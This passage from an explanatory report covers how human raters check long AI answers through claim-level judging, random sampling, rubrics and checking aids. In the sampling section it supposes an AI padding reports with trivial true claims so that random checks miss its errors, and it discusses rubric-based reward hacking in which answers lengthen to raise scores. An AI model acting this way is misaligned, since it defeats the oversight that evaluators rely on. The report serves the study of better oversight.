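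A display could also highlight the passages in an answer where the AI's confidence is lowest. Kim and colleagues describe several studies of such highlighting and of wording that expresses uncertainty. Some kinds of uncertainty information helped people decide when to rely on an AI, and others didn't. These studies concern a related problem, reliance, rather than the amount of text. Highlighting should suit long answers because it shows raters where to spend their time. But both highlighting and matching a model's wording to its confidence work only if that confidence tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Otherwise raters may skip the claims that need checking.

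### Judging claim by claim

Researchers usually ask people for one judgment of a whole text. Krishna and colleagues found 44 papers in which people had evaluated long summaries, and 37 of those papers used whole-summary judgments. They compared this method with one in which raters decide whether the source supports each clause and the results are averaged. On 120 summaries of about 200 words, judging each clause reduced the spread between raters from 14.0 points to 7.8 on a 100-point scale.

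Judging clauses made the scores more precise but didn't change the ranking of the summarising systems. Different raters scored the stories under the two methods, which might explain part of the improvement. Krishna and colleagues didn't vary the length of the summaries, so their study is again evidence from a related problem.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, come closer to a direct test because they measured how feedback on individual passages changed the length of a model's answers. Workers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, marked false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault and used all three to train a small language model.

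Without the reward for relevance, the average answer became about 76% longer, and the model copied large amounts of text from its sources. Ordinary training on the same workers' preferences reduced factual errors but made irrelevant and repetitive text more common than before training. Training on detailed feedback reduced factual errors further without that side effect. People who compared the two models' answers preferred those from the model trained on detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases and those from the other model in 24.5%, with the rest tied.

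Penalising irrelevance also has drawbacks. In a comparison of three settings, the one that gave relevance the most weight produced answers about a third shorter than the one that gave it the least, but they were less accurate and less complete. Marking up answers also covered fewer of them, since workers spent about six minutes on a question whether they marked up one answer or compared four.

Marking irrelevant passages may help the raters themselves if the interface could then hide those passages before asking for an overall score. In Kemmelmeier's experiments on dilution, telling people to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones did not reduce the effect until they removed the irrelevant ones.

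*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method in which annotators mark what they like and dislike in an answer and say why. The model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers train it to prefer each new version to the one before. This worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers. Because each pair of versions differs in only one passage, a large difference in length should rarely decide which version wins, though the researchers tested the quality of training, not length bias.

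### Checking a random sample

Raters often don't have time to check every claim. Suppose a rater has 30 minutes to judge an AI report that makes 40 claims, four of them false. At the usual pace of the Google DeepMind raters, about 2.4 minutes per claim, checking all 40 would take about 95 minutes.

The rater could read the report and give it one overall score. This lets the rater consider things that can't be judged from any single claim, such as whether the argument makes sense and whether it leaves out something important. But the rater decides which claims to look up and may look up none. Someone who sees only the score can't tell how much the rater checked.

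Alternatively, software could pick ten claims at random, and the rater could check those and the report's central claim. The 11 checks would take about 26 minutes. The sample misses all four false claims only if all four are among the 30 that the software didn't pick:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

A random sample of ten claims has about a 70% chance of including at least one false claim. It has only a 25% chance of including the central claim, so that claim needs a separate check.

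The rater would then report how many of the ten claims were false. That number is only a rough guide to the whole report. Even if nine of the 40 claims were false, ten random checks would find none of them about 5% of the time. If the claims were harder and the rater worked at the slower pace of 14.2 an hour, the rater could check only the central claim and six others, and the chance that those six included a false claim would fall to 49%.

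An AI could make its errors harder to find by adding true but trivial claims.

| Report | Share of claims that are false | Chance that ten random claims include a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 claims, 4 false | 10% | 70% |
| The same report plus 40 trivial true claims | 5% | 42% |
| 80 claims, 8 false | 10% | 67% |

When evaluators check a sample of a report's claims, making the report longer hardly affects the sample if the share of false claims stays the same. Padding the report with easy truths lowers that share, so the sample is likely to contain fewer false claims. One defence is to sample only from claims that the conclusion depends on, though somebody has to identify them first.

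The raters' mistakes may be a bigger problem. Suppose they misjudge one claim in four, whether it is true or false. In a typical sample of nine true claims and one false one, they would mark three claims as false on average, and most of those would be true. The report would seem to have an error rate of 30% instead of 10%. A second check of every claim marked as false would remove many of these false alarms.

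Krishna and colleagues scored their summaries using a random half of the clause judgments. Roughly 89% to 95% of summary pairs stayed in the same order as with the full set, but the spread between raters rose by 30% to 40%. The researchers warn that a partial check may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. Partial checks are therefore better suited to comparing models over many reports than to approving one important report.

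### Scoring against a rubric

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, uses a separate rubric, or list of criteria with points, for each conversation. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, the points can be positive or negative. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula:

score = total points for the criteria that the answer meets / total positive points available

Irrelevant facts earn no points on such a rubric. But a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so critics object that rubrics still reward length. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 76.1% of HealthBench's criteria as rewarding the presence of something and only 22.5% as rewarding its absence. When the researchers trained a small model against medical rubrics, its HealthBench score rose and then levelled off, while its answers kept getting longer.

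Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical questions. An AI grader scored the answers against rubrics written by physicians. Scores rose by 0.058, on a scale that goes up to 1, for every 1,000 extra characters. In one part of the benchmark, the second and fourth models were 0.011 apart, a gap that about 200 extra characters could close. Some of the increase may be deserved, since a detailed answer can include more of what the physicians wanted.

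Rubrics can also miss false claims. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compares the scores of medical answers with those of versions containing invented claims. On HealthBench, rubrics with more criteria gave the two versions the same score less often. But adding criteria helped only up to a point, because a criterion helps only if it bears on the false claim.

#### Replies to the objection

Longer answers may score higher because they are more complete. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had AI models answer 24 open-ended exam questions and grade the answers. On any one question, longer answers tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. Yet one model's answers averaged 2.3 times the length of another's, and the two models scored almost the same, 0.868 and 0.875. Lin concludes that the graders rewarded coverage rather than length. This is plausible, but the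 comparison covers only two models, so a small bonus for length could have hidden a small difference in quality.

Graders can also subtract points for length. HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for clinicians' questions, does this, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same method to another version, HealthBench Hard, deducting 7.84 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters. The medical model KMed-31B ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the deduction, but below both after it. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 1,700 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra 2,400 characters lowered its score by about 19 points, which is fair only if they were of no use to the reader.

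The smaller deduction on HealthBench Professional, 2.94 points per 1,000 characters, has already led some developers to shorten their systems' answers. *MDIA* (2026) capped its medical system's answers at 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. If that score includes the deduction, the cap reduced the penalty by nearly five points but raised the score by only one, so the shorter answers must have met fewer of the criteria. In the paper's sample, answers under 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out content required by the rubrics.

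Another approach, used by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, is to give no points to an answer that makes any safety-critical error on the physicians' list, however many other criteria it meets. This prevents extra coverage from making up for a dangerous mistake, but only if the physicians listed that mistake beforehand.

Abandoning rubrics wouldn't remove the link between scores and length either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between the length of student essays and the single overall scores people gave them. For an AI model scoring the same essays, the correlation was 0.39. The longer essays may have been better, so the difference doesn't prove that the human markers were biased.

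#### What a rubric needs

Rubrics help only if they are good. In a test described in *RubricBench* (2026), people choosing between two answers picked the better one 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by an AI. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rubrics written by experts can also be flawed. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of HealthBench Professional's criteria for combining several demands and 65.4% for being too rigid or not matching what they were meant to measure.

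Good rubrics also take a lot of work to write. Zhao, Yang and colleagues needed 14 clinicians to produce their benchmark, which has about five criteria for each open-ended case. Lin's results suggest that the correct answer is the most valuable part of a rubric. When Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, AI graders agreed with one another as much as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, a measure of their agreement fell from 0.89 to 0.63, and scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100. A rubric for work that nobody knows how to check can't include an official answer.

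### Deciding before seeing the AI's case

Some measures try to make raters think harder. In experiments on dilution, making people accountable for their judgments had mixed results, while asking them to consider the opposite conclusion had a better result. Raters could also commit to a verdict before they see the AI's argument, so that they have their own view to compare it with.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this on a related problem. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers found no significant differences between the last three groups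 and combined them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Decide first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three measures reduced over-reliance but didn't make people significantly more accurate overall. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time under these measures, compared with 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately. That may be a good trade for an overseer who cares most about catching errors. But on the questions the AI got wrong, people under these measures still did much worse than people with no AI.

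People also found the three designs more complex, and across the experiment they tended to do worst on the AI's mistakes when using the designs they liked and trusted most. Raters who can choose their own interface might therefore choose one that makes them miss more errors. When the AI was wrong, the three designs significantly improved how people who enjoy mental effort did on the whole task, including the replacement, while others improved significantly only at picking the ingredient.

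Another proposal is to show a short answer first and the details on request. The button is the closest of the three to this proposal, but it hid the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation, while a short answer would reveal the conclusion at once. Raters might also never open the details. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, well over half of the participants never clicked on a source, so if a developer hides the evidence behind a link, raters may judge quickly from the conclusion alone.

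Deciding on an answer before reading the AI's takes little effort when the question is which planet is closest to Earth. It takes far more for a 40-claim report, since forming an independent view could mean repeating the research. A rater could still write down which evidence would settle the question before reading the report. This might make irrelevant details easier to ignore, but it would need to be tested separately.

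### Making answers cheaper to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose between doing a task alone, checking the AI's work and simply accepting its answer. Accepting takes the least effort, so people will often do it unless checking is easy or they would lose something by making a mistake. By this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

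The researchers tested the idea with mazes that each had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the correct exit 80% of the time, and some participants saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. At that size, checking whether the route went through a wall was much easier than finding the way out alone.

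The researchers then gave other participants the same route as a list of written directions, such as "left, up, right". These participants accepted more wrong exits than those who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as those who got no explanation. The directions contained the information needed to find the error, but participants had to trace every step on the maze to use it. Detailed AI answers may fail in the same way, by giving raters everything they need in a form that takes too long to use.

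In a smaller test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. When the route stopped at the wall instead, people did better than with written directions but worse than with the color change. The groups were small and the researchers hadn't registered a prediction, but the result suggests people will reject a wrong answer if the error is obvious enough.

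In another experiment with the largest mazes, people also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But the bonus in the Google DeepMind trial didn't eliminate over-reliance, perhaps because checking the AI's reasoning still took too much effort, or because raters didn't realise they needed to check it.

None of these experiments varied the number of facts in an AI answer, so they support the account only on a related problem. The account does explain why extra detail can do harm even when all of it is true. Ten more citations make an answer slower to check but don't make the question easier to answer independently, so evaluators are more tempted to accept the answer without checking it. Putting the decisive claim first, with the quotation or calculation that supports it, should make checking faster and reduce that temptation.

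The mazes were an unusually favourable case because every wrong route had to cross a wall, and anyone who followed the route could see where. A written argument can leave out its weakest step, as the long Venus answer does. Readers who check every stated fact will then miss the mistake, even if each check is easy.
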